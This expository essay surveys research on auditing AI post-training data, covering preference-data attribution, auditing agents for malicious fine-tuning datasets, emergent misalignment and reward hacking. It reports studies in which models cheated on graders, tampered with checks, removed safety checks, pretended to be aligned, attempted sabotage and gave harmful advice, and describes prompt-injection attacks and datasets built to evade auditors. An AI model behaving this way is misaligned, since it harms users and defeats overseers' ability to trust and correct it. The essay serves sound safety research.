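In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) looked for the reasons behind annotators' choices between two responses without guessing those reasons beforehand. They turned each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one embedding from the other. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on these differences. This small network describes a long list of numbers as a combination of a few "features", which often match ideas that people recognise. It learned 32 features for each dataset, about four of which applied to a typical pair.

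GPT-5 looked at five pairs in which a feature was strong and described the difference in a few words, such as "uses emojis". A smaller model applied that description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers dropped any feature whose description didn't hold up. Finally, they estimated how each feature affected the annotators' choices:

$$\Pr(\text{A preferred})=\sigma(\alpha+\beta z+\gamma \ell)$$

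Here $z$ is how much more of the feature response A has than response B, $\ell$ is how much longer A is, and $\sigma$ is the same function as in InstructGPT's reward model. A positive $\beta$ means that annotators tended to favour the feature. The equation includes length because annotators often prefer longer answers, and without that term a feature could appear to be favoured only because it is common in long ones.

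Across seven datasets, these few features achieved on average 67% of a full reward model's improvement over guessing. The most worrying result came from LMArena, a public site where people vote between two chatbots' answers. Refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and in the pairs where this feature was strongest, the losing response was often right to refuse. The researchers reversed the preference in the 1,000 pairs that showed the feature most strongly. Training a reward model on the changed data raised accuracy on a safety test from 8.9% to 46.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. A person could read 1,000 pairs before deciding whether to change them.

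The method examines only the differences between two responses, so if both are harmful in the same way, subtracting one from the other removes the evidence. Such pairs may have been common in Anthropic's early preference data. Movva and colleagues also left out mathematics and programming questions because an embedding is unlikely to show whether an answer is correct. Those subjects now make up most of the post-training data that some developers describe.

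Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, examined preference data using the model that was about to train on it. They ran Llama-3.1-8B, after SFT, over Olmo 3's preference data and used a sparse autoencoder to describe its internal activity on each prompt and response as a set of features. They then grouped the prompts and the features. For each pairing of a prompt group with a feature group, they measured how much more of the features the preferred responses had than the rejected ones, and subtracted the same measure for the rest of the data. When the result is large, the method predicts that training will teach the model to show more of those features on similar prompts.

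The researchers then trained the model with DPO and compared the predictions with the actual changes. On a scale where 1 is perfect, predictions about broad features of the responses scored 0.9, and predictions tied to particular kinds of prompt scored 0.58. The results are impressive, especially since the earlier attempt to predict changes in Olmo 3's values from data was inconclusive. But Bhalla and colleagues predicted changes in the model's internal features on prompts from the same dataset, which is probably easier than predicting how it will answer new questions.

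*Predictive Data Debugging* comes from Goodfire, a company that is building the method into a product. It puts the dataset at about 260,000 pairs, more than the 150,000 given earlier for Olmo 3, perhaps because different versions of the model used different sets. Some pairs rewarded the model for going along with harmful requests framed as fiction. Others rewarded praise for nonsensical theories of physics, or web links that looked helpful but were nearly always invented. One group involved requests for fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond and pass gas until the fish die; the preferred response told the story and the rejected one declined. After training, the model did all of these things more often.

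A reviewer would be unlikely to write a test for the fish. The fault in the physics answers was almost as hard to detect, because general tests of sycophancy showed little change.

Finding these faults was easier than fixing them. The researchers tried to correct four behaviours that appeared only with certain kinds of prompt, and the improvement was statistically reliable only for the invented links. Removing the questionable fan fiction from the preference data did not stop the model from writing it. The researchers then found a much larger group of such examples in the SFT data, which a reviewer who checked only the preference data would have missed.

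### Predicting a change of character, and tracing one back

A reviewer who already has a trait in mind, such as flattery, can use a simpler method. The reviewer averages the model's internal activity over flattering responses and subtracts the average over neutral ones. The result is a list of numbers, called a vector, that represents flattery within that model. A 2025 method called persona vectors uses these lists to find training data associated with a trait. Training on examples that closely match a trait's vector should push the model towards that trait, so a developer can estimate the effect beforehand.

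Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* extends the idea to any behaviour that changes during training. After DPO, OLMo 2 7B complied with some harmful requests that it had refused before, but only when the request came with an instruction about format, such as a word limit. Goodfire collected 150 prompts that showed the change. For each, it subtracted the internal activity for the old response from the activity for the new one, and it averaged the results into a single vector $v$, called a probe. It then scored all 378,000 preference pairs by

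$$\text{score}=\cos\big(h(y^{+})-h(y^{-}),\;v\big)$$

where $h(y^{+})$ and $h(y^{-})$ are the model's activity on the preferred and rejected responses. The score is near 1 when a pair pushes the model towards the new behaviour and near −1 when it pushes the other way. In the pairs with the highest scores, the preferred response complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected one refused.

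Goodfire tested the ranking by changing the data and retraining the model. Removing the top 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the set, reduced the harmful behaviour by 63% without lowering scores on mathematics, instruction following or excessive refusal. Swapping the preferred and rejected responses in the top pairs reduced the behaviour by 78% but slightly lowered mathematics scores. The largest reduction, 84%, came from removing the data from four of the 20 models that wrote the responses. The three changes may not have affected the same number of pairs, but the last one shows the value of recording which model wrote each response.

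Goodfire compared the probe with two alternatives. One was a language model that judged how toxic each response was. The other used gradients, the directions in which training on an example would move the model's parameters. If $g_i$ is the gradient of the model's error on example $i$, one small training step of size $\eta$ moves the parameters by $-\eta g_i$. The error on a behaviour $b$ then changes by about

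$$-\eta\, g_b\cdot g_i$$

so if the two gradients point in similar directions, the example makes the behaviour more likely. Influence functions refine this by estimating how the fully trained model would differ without the example. An exact calculation needs a table with as many rows and columns as the model has parameters, or 49 quintillion entries for a model with 7 billion, so researchers use approximations.

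| Method | Cost for 378,000 pairs | Cost for 10 million at the same rate |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | $30 | $800 |
| Gradients | $320 | $8,500 |
| Language-model judge | $500 | $13,000 |

All three are cheap compared with years of human reading, but the right-hand column assumes pairs of the same length and, for the first two methods, a model of the same size. Longer pairs and larger models would cost more. The $30 also excludes the work of building the probe, for which Goodfire generated and scored about 3.2 million responses.

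The probe did best when Goodfire removed many pairs, but the judge and the gradient method did better when it removed the fewest. A person has time to read only the top of a list, so the probe, though it is the cheapest method, may not be the best one for choosing what to read.

A simpler way to trace behaviour is to search the training data for text that appears word for word in a model's output, as Ai2's OLMoTrace tool does. This suits a distinctive name such as Jones Foods, but a model with a habit of complying may not repeat any particular phrase from its training data.

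The probe also depends on knowing the behaviour, which in this case meant training the model first. Goodfire tried a version that didn't need that knowledge, matching a random sample of test prompts to a random sample of preference pairs. This revealed a general rise in compliance with harmful requests, but Goodfire does not claim that this version would have singled out the role of the formatting instructions.

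### Agents that audit a dataset and its model together

An AI agent can combine several of these methods by reading some of the data, identifying a possible problem and testing the model for it. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, built such an agent for companies that let customers fine-tune their models. A customer might upload a dataset that trains the model to drop its safeguards, even though each example looks harmless by itself.

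The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4. It could read the dataset one example at a time or request a summary of it, query both the original and the fine-tuned model, run a safety test, and write code. It then gave a risk score from 0 to 10. The researchers had it audit eight malicious datasets and five benign ones, 20 times each. They also tested a supervisor agent that read the reports from ten separate audits before giving its own score.

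| What the agent could use | Attacks detected with no false alarms | Attacks detected with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Both models only | 0% | 1.4% |
| Dataset only | 18.1% | 23.1% |
| Dataset and both models | 5.6% | 20.3% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% |
| Dataset and both models, with a supervisor | 49.4% | 50.7% |

An agent that could only question the models found almost nothing, because many of the attacks worked only when the question was asked in the right way. By reading the data, the agent could work out what to ask. In a dataset where only 1% of the examples were bad, it found the problem using the summary, which covered every example. It did worst on numbers-only data from a misaligned teacher model, where the misalignment does not show in the text.

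The false-alarm rates come from 100 audits of five benign datasets, so a rate of 1% means one false alarm. Allowing that one false alarm raised the detection rate with all tools from 6.2% to 56.2%, and a different choice of benign datasets could have changed that result substantially. Some of the high scores for benign datasets were also partly justified. One dataset, in Kashmiri, had made the model refuse harmful requests less reliably, though nobody intended this.

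Egler and colleagues say attackers could still often evade the agent. Today's more capable models would probably do better, but people designing malicious datasets can use them too.

### 225 real faults among 100,000 false alarms

Bad examples may be so rare that even a good screen mostly flags good ones. Take the earlier case of 250 bad examples among 10 million, and suppose that a screen catches 90% of the bad examples and wrongly flags only 1% of the good ones. It flags

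$$0.9\times 250=225\ \text{bad examples}$$

$$0.01\times 9{,}999{,}750\approx 100{,}000\ \text{good examples}$$

so only about one flag in 445 is correct. If the flagged examples averaged about 5,300 words, as the earlier sampling estimates assumed, one person would need about 21 years to read them all. If they averaged 300 words, it would take a little over a year.

A developer who only wants cleaner data could delete every flagged example unread. That would remove 1% of the dataset and leave 25 bad examples. In Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments, 100 bad examples were too few to plant a backdoor, but that backdoor was simple, so 100 is not a safe limit in general. The 100,000 false alarms may also have something in common. If the screen tends to flag anything about weapons, deleting what it flags would also remove the examples that train the model to refuse requests for help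 with them.

Anyone who has to explain what is wrong with the data needs to read at least part of it. Even this screen would help, because bad examples are about 90 times as common among the flagged examples as in the whole set. By the rule of three, a random sample needs about 1,300 examples to have a 95% chance of including a bad one if it is drawn from the flagged examples, and about 120,000 if it is drawn from the whole set.

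Ranking the examples by score can help much more. Suppose the scores of good and bad examples follow bell curves of the same width, set far enough apart to give the screen the error rates above. The 1,000 highest-scoring examples would then include about 110 bad ones, and the top 100 would include about 50. Real scores are unlikely to follow these curves so closely, because any large dataset contains some very odd but good examples that could fill the top of the list.

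A second screen with the same error rates would reduce the false alarms to about 1,000 while keeping about 200 of the bad examples, so one flag in six would be correct. This assumes that the two screens make mistakes independently. If the second screen repeated half of the first screen's false alarms, about 50,000 would remain. Running the same model twice with a reworded prompt might do little better.

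Grouping works if the bad examples resemble one another. Software could sort the flagged examples into about 450 groups of similar ones, each with a little over 200 members. A reviewer could then read five from each group, or 2,250 in total, and the bad group should stand out because all five of its examples would share the same fault. An attacker could make this harder by varying the subject and wording of the bad examples.

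The order of grouping and screening also matters. The groups of prompts that Bhalla and colleagues identified often held about 0.1% of the data, or around 260 pairs. In a dataset of 10 million, a group with the same share would have 10,000 examples, and 250 bad ones would make up only 2.5% of it.

### When models check other models' text

Models wrote much of the data that these tools would check, so a model acting as judge may overlook faults it shares with the author model. GPT-4o's preference for polite but often wrong mathematics answers, mentioned earlier, is some evidence of a related weakness. If a teacher model writes explanations that are confident and tidy but mistaken, a judge with similar preferences may grade them highly, and a human reviewer who saw only the grades would never read the explanations.

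Using a judge from another company reduces this risk but may not remove it, since both companies' models may have learned from similar public data or the same teacher models. Djuhera and colleagues compared their reward model with a second one and reached similar conclusions. Their findings are therefore less likely to be due to a quirk of one model, but two reward models can share a bias.

As another safeguard, a developer can measure how well the screen works by planting known faults in a copy of the dataset and counting how many it finds. This test works however closely the screen resembles the model that wrote the data. If the screen finds 45 of 50, its true detection rate for faults of that kind is probably between 78% and 97%. The false-alarm rate is harder to measure, because someone has to read a sample of the other flagged examples to see which contain real faults.

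The planted faults have to resemble the ones that matter in both kind and rarity. Goodfire reports that it deliberately added goblins to the data, then found and removed them. In the paper's version of this test, the researchers altered the data for 5% of prompts, which is 2,000 times the rate of 250 in 10 million. They also built each planted trait's detection vector from separate examples of that trait, so the test mainly shows that they could suppress a fault they already knew about. The test would be more convincing if one team planted the faults and another looked for them without knowing what they were.

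Egler and colleagues' test came closer to this, because they did not tell the agent which datasets were malicious or what kinds of attack to expect. But an attacker who knows that a model will review the data can also tailor the data to mislead it, for instance by adding examples that describe the dataset as harmless. The researchers tried to distract the agent and failed, though they think a more skilled attacker might succeed.

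### Results that come only from open data

None of these studies covers the complete post-training data of a frontier model. The largest, *Fixing It in Post*, labelled about two million examples. Bhalla and colleagues worked with models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Egler and colleagues used commercial models, including GPT-4.1, but fine-tuned them on their own datasets and never saw OpenAI's post-training data. All the studies examined SFT or preference data, and none screened RL environments or rollouts. The closest a frontier developer has come to such screening is Anthropic's automated review of its environments, but the company has not published the review's detection or false-alarm rates.

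According to Ai2 (2026), Goodfire chose Olmo because tracing the loss of safety required the individual preference pairs, the model from before and after DPO, and a training recipe that others could repeat. A frontier developer has all of these for its own model, but almost nobody outside the company does.

Repeating the training is the most convincing test of whether certain examples caused a fault, but it is also the most expensive test to run on a very large model. A developer could use a smaller model with the same data, but that model may react differently. For example, the harmful behaviour that Goodfire traced in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 was stronger in the 32-billion-parameter version.

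## Can review be confined to the part that shapes conduct?

A reviewer who wants to know how a model will treat people may not need to read most of its post-training data. Much of what developers have added since InstructGPT teaches mathematics, programming and tool use. The examples that teach a model when to refuse, or how to answer a contested moral question, are still few, and people still choose them with some care. A defender of the tractability argument could therefore limit it to the data meant to shape conduct.

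### How small the conduct data can be

Nemotron 3 Ultra's safety data supports this reply. About 45,000 of the 135,000 safety examples are English originals, and the rest are translations. If the originals average 300 words, one person could read them all in about six months, whereas reading all the main SFT data would take 2,050 years.

Some conduct datasets are smaller still. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (Sencar, Beka and colleagues, 2026) describes how seven scholars spent about a year turning a set of Islamic ethical, theological and legal principles into training examples. The scholars put questions to several language models, kept the questions that drew at least one unacceptable answer, and then wrote, edited or selected a better answer. They produced 2,782 SFT examples on 2,546 different questions. For 2,243 of those questions, the records also held at least one answer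 that a scholar had explicitly rejected, which allowed 5,386 preference pairs to be built.

The researchers added this material to an existing post-training mixture, bringing the total to about 2.94 million SFT examples and 195,000 preference pairs, though their table of training settings lists 3,007,676 SFT examples. The new data made up about 0.1% of the SFT examples and 2.8% of the preference pairs. A reviewer could read all 2,782 of its answers in less than two working weeks if they were as long as those the trained model later gave.

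To measure the effect, Sencar and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model with and without the new data. Three senior scholars compared answers to 150 new questions without knowing which model had produced each answer. They preferred the model with the new SFT data in 51.3% of judgments and the one without it in 14.4%, and called the rest ties or joint failures. Adding the preference pairs made no statistically reliable difference.

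The result is encouraging but probably overstates the gain, because the judges had led the teams that built the data, and longer answers tended to win. The new model's answers averaged 340 words against 152. Even so, a thousandth of the data seems to have changed how the model handled a whole class of questions.

That finding also creates a problem for the reply. If one thousandth of the SFT data can do this, another thousandth might do something similar, and the experiment didn't test that because it held the other 2.94 million examples constant. Scores on standard tests barely moved, so the new conduct data left the model's skills mostly unchanged. But review can be confined to conduct data only if the data that teaches skills doesn't also change conduct.

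Finding all the conduct data is also a problem, because some of it isn't labeled "safety". NVIDIA trained one of its teacher models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a CV or a support ticket. One model repeatedly rewrote each hidden instruction until a second model obeyed it, and NVIDIA kept only the attacks that worked. The grader checks whether the agent made the particular tool call the attacker wanted. A reviewer could ask whether an agent that made a slightly different harmful call would pass. Neither this material nor the training that taught Ultra to abstain when unsure is included in the 135,000 examples.

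### Reviewing the rules instead of the examples

A reviewer could narrow the work further by reading the written rules, prompts and graders that a developer uses to make its conduct data. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec and Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude, so anyone can read the rules in them and object. Both documents describe at length, in ordinary prose, how the company wants its models to behave, and both companies say they use them in training.

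The rules' effect on the data is harder to establish. Neither company releases the full set of examples, rubrics and preference pairs it derived from its document, so outsiders mostly have to take the company's word that the data follows the rules.

Sencar and colleagues' dataset is an unusually clear example of how much a set of rules can leave open. Three teams worked from the same principles, but one wrote or edited 99.8% of its answers, while another took 47.3% of its answers word for word from language models. Theology accounted for 56% of the second team's questions, and the first team covered far more politics and medicine. A reader could not have learned of these differences from the principles alone.

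The three team leaders, who had helped write the principles, also disagreed often when they judged the finished models. Their agreement on individual questions was 0.14, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. Some disagreement is unsurprising, since they had four verdicts to choose from and many pairs of answers were close. They agreed on which model was better overall. But if people who helped write the principles apply them this differently, a reviewer can't work out the examples from the principles.

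Graders can also depart from their instructions. For chat, NVIDIA uses a reward model that can judge two responses against written principles, so its developers can change the principles between rounds without retraining it. Such a model is much easier to review than one with no instructions. However, NVIDIA observes that larger, more capable models increasingly exploit weaknesses in the reward model. Having the reward model reason before it judges reduces the problem, but substantial failures remain.

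A review of the rules is still worth doing first, because a bad policy can affect every example made under it. But the review would miss an omission like the one in Claude Opus 4's training unless it also covered a sample of the output and a list of the datasets actually used.

### When programming lessons change the answers to other questions

Both forms of confined review assume that a model can learn to program from millions of examples without learning anything about how to treat people. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) found a case in which this is false. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered, without warning, with code that contained a security vulnerability. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming.

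*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), a later study by several of the same researchers, reports a 20% rate of misaligned answers on the original test questions and a 65% rate when the researchers reworded the questions to resemble coding tasks. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B showed the effect most strongly of the models Betley and colleagues tested.

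Betley and colleagues used two controls. In the first, models trained on secure answers to the same requests did not become broadly misaligned. In the second, the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class, and models trained on the same insecure answers apparently did not become broadly misaligned either. Since the insecure answers were identical, the difference must have come from the requests. A reviewer who scanned only the code could not have distinguished the harmful dataset from the one that looked safe.

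In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI reproduced the effect and tested how far it extends. They wrote correct and incorrect answers to questions in eight subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. Training GPT-4o on any of the incorrect sets made it broadly misaligned, while training on the correct sets did not. After training on bad car maintenance advice, the model suggested robbing a bank and running a Ponzi scheme when asked for ways to make money quickly. Subtly wrong answers, which a reviewer would be more likely to miss, caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

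Wang and colleagues think the model learns a character. Its pretraining data includes much text by and about unpleasant people. When fine-tuning rewards bad advice, imitating such a person is an easy way to produce it, and the model then also imitates that person on money, politics and violence. Using a sparse autoencoder, the researchers found a feature that was active on quotes from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

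### What limits the effect

Several results favour confining review to the data that shapes conduct. Correct answers rarely cause emergent misalignment, and *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) also found this in every model and subject it tested. Developers work hard to make their capability data correct.

Ordinary mistakes also seem less dangerous than deliberate ones. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on vulnerable code from public projects and on wrong answers people had given to mathematics questions. Excluding models that had become incoherent, fewer than 1% of answers were misaligned. In mixtures of correct and deliberately incorrect answers, misalignment appeared when 25% of health answers were incorrect, but only at 75% for code. It also helps that RL, which mostly taught Olmo 3 skills, changed its values least.

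Some researchers doubt that the effect is stable. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but that much of the cure came from a difference in response length. When the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and cure them again. This suggests caution about Wang and colleagues' finding that 120 examples of secure code were enough to restore GPT-4o.

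The training method may also matter. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an experiment on a 32-billion-parameter model in which LoRA training on insecure code brought out a misaligned persona, but full fine-tuning on the same data did not. It also gives a misalignment rate of 21.4% for a fully fine-tuned model of that size, so full fine-tuning does not reliably prevent misalignment.

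Harmless data can also make an existing fault worse. Wang and colleagues started with a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse, and 7% of its answers were misaligned, mostly in a few narrow areas. Further training on harmless human-written data or on examples of reward hacking as much as tripled that rate. Someone who reviewed only the new data would have had no reason to expect this.

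### Cheating on code, then cheating elsewhere

Developers don't knowingly fill their training sets with insecure code, but some of their RL environments reward cheating. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied the effects of such cheating in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. In one version, they gave a model documents about reward hacks and then trained it with RL on coding environments from Anthropic's production training. After the model learned to cheat, it also pretended to be aligned, cooperated with malicious users and attempted sabotage in separate tests. The wider misconduct did not appear when the researchers prevented the cheating.

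According to Dubiński and colleagues, standard safety training on chat-like prompts eliminated the model's misalignment on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained when the model worked as an agent. Someone who reviewed the safety data and then tested the model in conversation would have concluded that the misalignment was gone.

The effect varies a good deal between models. Wang and colleagues compared two versions of OpenAI's o3-mini. The version trained under a weak grader learned to cheat on about 80% of programming tasks, while the one trained under a stricter grader hardly cheated. Neither gave any misaligned answers on the study's main test. But the cheating model more often claimed results it could only have obtained with tools it didn't have, and more often removed safety checks that got in the way of its task.

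Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute used open models, including Olmo 3, to repeat Anthropic's experiment in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. The models consistently learned to cheat but only sometimes became misaligned. Anthropic's strong result may therefore depend partly on its models or environments, which outsiders can't examine.

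A model can also pick up cheating from SFT data before RL begins. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez (2026) built a small environment in which a model could either solve an arithmetic puzzle or tamper with the program that checked its answer. Another model wrote all the SFT examples. When as little as 1% of them showed tampering, the model being trained went back to tampering during RL, and its cheating spread beyond the original kind of task. Developers usually also run SFT before RL.

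### Faults that good data hides

In a real post-training mixture, harmless data greatly outnumbers the bad. One might expect that to help, and on ordinary tests it does. Dubiński and colleagues mixed the insecure code with harmless chat, or trained on the chat afterwards, and then asked the usual questions with and without a cue from the training data. For most of the coding experiments, the cue was an instruction to format the answer as a piece of Python text:

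| Training data | Model | Misaligned answers, no cue | Misaligned answers, with cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% chat | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% chat | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% chat | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 chat examples | GPT-4o | near zero | 0.41% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near zero | 7.1% |

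Even a mixture with 5% insecure code left some misalignment behind the cue. The last row, where the cue was a request framed as material for a class, means that one of Betley and colleagues' two controls was not as clean as it had seemed. (GPT-4o did much better there, at 0.3%.)

Dubiński and colleagues suggest that a model can fit bad examples either by becoming worse in general or by learning to behave badly in contexts that resemble the examples. Training on harmless chat data corrects the general change, because a generally worse model would fit that data poorly. It has little effect on bad behaviour in coding contexts, because the chat data contains no coding examples.

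The cue can be an ordinary subject. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes. The fish recipes, 20% of the total, contained poison. The model answered standard questions safely, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. Someone who had seen the recipes would know to ask about fish, but a reviewer who had set them aside as capability data would have little reason to.

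Developers can try to prevent the effect with inoculation prompting. They tell the model during training that the bad behaviour is acceptable or wanted, then leave out that instruction when people use the model. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that this reduced misalignment from reward hacking by 75–90%, and Anthropic has begun using it to train Claude. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that inoculated models still gave misaligned answers, but very rarely, though its experiments covered only SFT.

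The instruction can itself become a cue for misaligned behavior. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on obviously false answers under an inoculation prompt. When they tested it with the same prompt, 21.6% of its answers were misaligned if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. Anthropic's RL also trains the model on its own text, and that text includes written-out reasoning, which helped in a separate experiment. This may be why Anthropic's results were better, but nobody has tested these cues in a full RL run.

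Changing what the model believes about cheating has worked less well. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, then on coding problems where it could cheat. The documents did not prevent misalignment. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) instead uses a removable set of parameters that already produces the unwanted trait during training, so that training is less likely to build the trait into the permanent parameters.

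### What to do about the capability data

Review can be confined to the data meant to shape conduct only if capability data doesn't affect conduct, and these experiments show that it sometimes does. They give little reason to think that correct, honest work in mathematics or programming seriously endangers a model's conduct. The risk they identify comes mainly from work that is deliberately wrong, careless of the user's safety, or rewarded for cheating. Most of the evidence comes from short fine-tuning runs on narrow data, so the size of the risk in a complete training pipeline is uncertain, but Anthropic did find the risk in environments from its own production training.

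Review of the capability data can therefore be narrower than review of the conduct data. The reviewer needs to check whether the answers are honest attempts, whether the code endangers whoever runs it, and whether the grader can be fooled. The reviewer doesn't need to judge whether each proof is elegant or each problem useful. Software can do part of this checking by scanning code for known vulnerabilities and looking for edits to tests.

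Sampling can help with the rest. A few hundred random examples should be enough to reveal cheating that appears in 1% of them, the level Khalifa and colleagues tested. The reviewer should draw a sample this size from each source, because 1% of one teacher's output could be a tiny share of the whole dataset. Wang and colleagues advise developers to prioritize checking data used near the end of training, which would be a sensible place to start.

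Testing the model after each stage would catch some of what the samples miss, and it is more informative than a single test at the end. For example, Sencar and colleagues' model answered some questions successfully when trained only on their SFT data but failed them when also trained on their preference pairs. A developer that keeps the version from before each stage can tell which stage caused a change. For RL, it can also train a comparison model on the same tasks with the loopholes closed, as the researchers did in *Shallow Beliefs*.

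These tests should cover agentic tasks as well as conversation, and should report different kinds of misconduct separately. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured eight kinds of misconduct across eight models and 13 fine-tuning datasets. Models with similar overall rates often misbehaved in different ways. A single score can also hide misconduct, as it did with OpenAI's cheating o3-mini, which scored zero on the main test.

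The developer can also look inside the model. Wang and colleagues saw their "toxic persona" feature become more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, before their test found any misaligned answers. But they already knew which feature to watch, and a different fault might not activate it.

The reviewer should also use the capability data to write the tests. For example, they could put ordinary questions inside a Python template if the dataset is full of them, or ask in the voice of a customer if it contains customer-service tasks. These tests will not find every cue. In one of Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, inoculation had almost entirely stopped a model from claiming to be Hitler, but the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" brought the claim back.
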